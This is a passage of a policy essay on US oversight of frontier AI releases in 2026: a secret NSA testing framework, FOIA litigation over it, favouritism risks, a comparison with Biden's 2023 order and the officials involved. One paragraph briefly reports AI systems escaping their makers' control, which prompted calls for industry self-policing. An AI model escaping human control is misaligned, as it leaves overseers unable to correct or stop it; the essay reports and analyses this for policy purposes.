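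Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus, who received the pages from the group, said the secret was out only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides agreed in September on producing documents, but in November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

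Two arguments support the secrecy, but neither explains why the public can't know who takes part or which law the government is relying on. A columnist at Semafor thought critics were wrong to fear that the government was hiding its methods, since it barely had any yet, and compared the situation to the early years of aviation. The NSA also has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the agency.

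The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, without anyone else knowing. It could also delay one company's model and let a competitor's through. There's no evidence that it has done either. The Center wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Such safeguards may be necessary anyway, because if judges treat a model's output as protected speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

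In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact but did not say how the government would monitor it, ABC News reported. Federal policy was again addressing loss of control, which Biden's order had named as a danger, but it left companies to handle the problem themselves.

| | Biden's order of 2023 | The system of 2026 |
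|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports; no power to block | Voluntary access on paper; export controls used to withdraw two models |
| Which models | A published limit of 10^26 operations | The NSA director decides, using a classified test |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results | The government, before release |
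| Openness | Public order and draft rules; confidential company reports | Public order; unpublished framework |
| Other subjects | Civil rights, labour, consumers, government use, hiring | Cyber defence, computer crime, hiring of specialists |

The 2026 system is stronger in the way that matters most for stopping a dangerous release. In June the government used the kind of power over Fable that Jeff Alstott told senators in 2023 it should have over unsafe models. But it acted without the independent assessors he recommended and had no published rule to cite to Anthropic. The June order is no more durable than Biden's, and the new system covers fewer dangers. For example, the order's definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at cyberattacks.

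### What carried over from 2023

Some of the earlier testing methods returned in 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that several of the tasks in Trump's June order resemble those in Biden's, and it cites the 2024 agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. A closer precedent is Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which directed the NSA's AI Security Center to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. Trump's order gave the NSA the same kind of work twenty months later. The tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the agency reused, but officials had earlier work to build on. Voluntary access, trusted partners and tests before release were familiar ideas by 2026, partly because the first institutes had practised them.

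The compute threshold did not return. Officials wanted to know what a model could do, and by 2026 they thought they could measure at least its cyber abilities directly.

CAISI, the institution created to do this work, had a smaller role. According to Politico's account of the Fable decision, a warning from Amazon prompted the meetings. It is unclear how much CAISI's own tests influenced the decision.

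Personnel is the least encouraging part of the record for the preparation strategy. The named officials in the June decision were Bessent, a former hedge fund manager; Cairncross, a former chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee; and Wiles, who had run Trump's campaign. None of them came through the fellowships and think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. Staff who did may have advised them, but this can't be confirmed because the order's drafters are unnamed and the framework's documents are closed.

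One prepared expert, Collin Burns, nearly got a senior post. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In April, the administration reversed his appointment to lead CAISI within days of making it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that his ties to Anthropic were the reason. If so, he lost the job because of the same experience that made him useful for judging a model like Mythos.

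Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and a few to industry. It described them as waiting and hoping to write national policy again. In these jobs they could publish and brief Congress, but they had no say in whether Fable stayed on the market.
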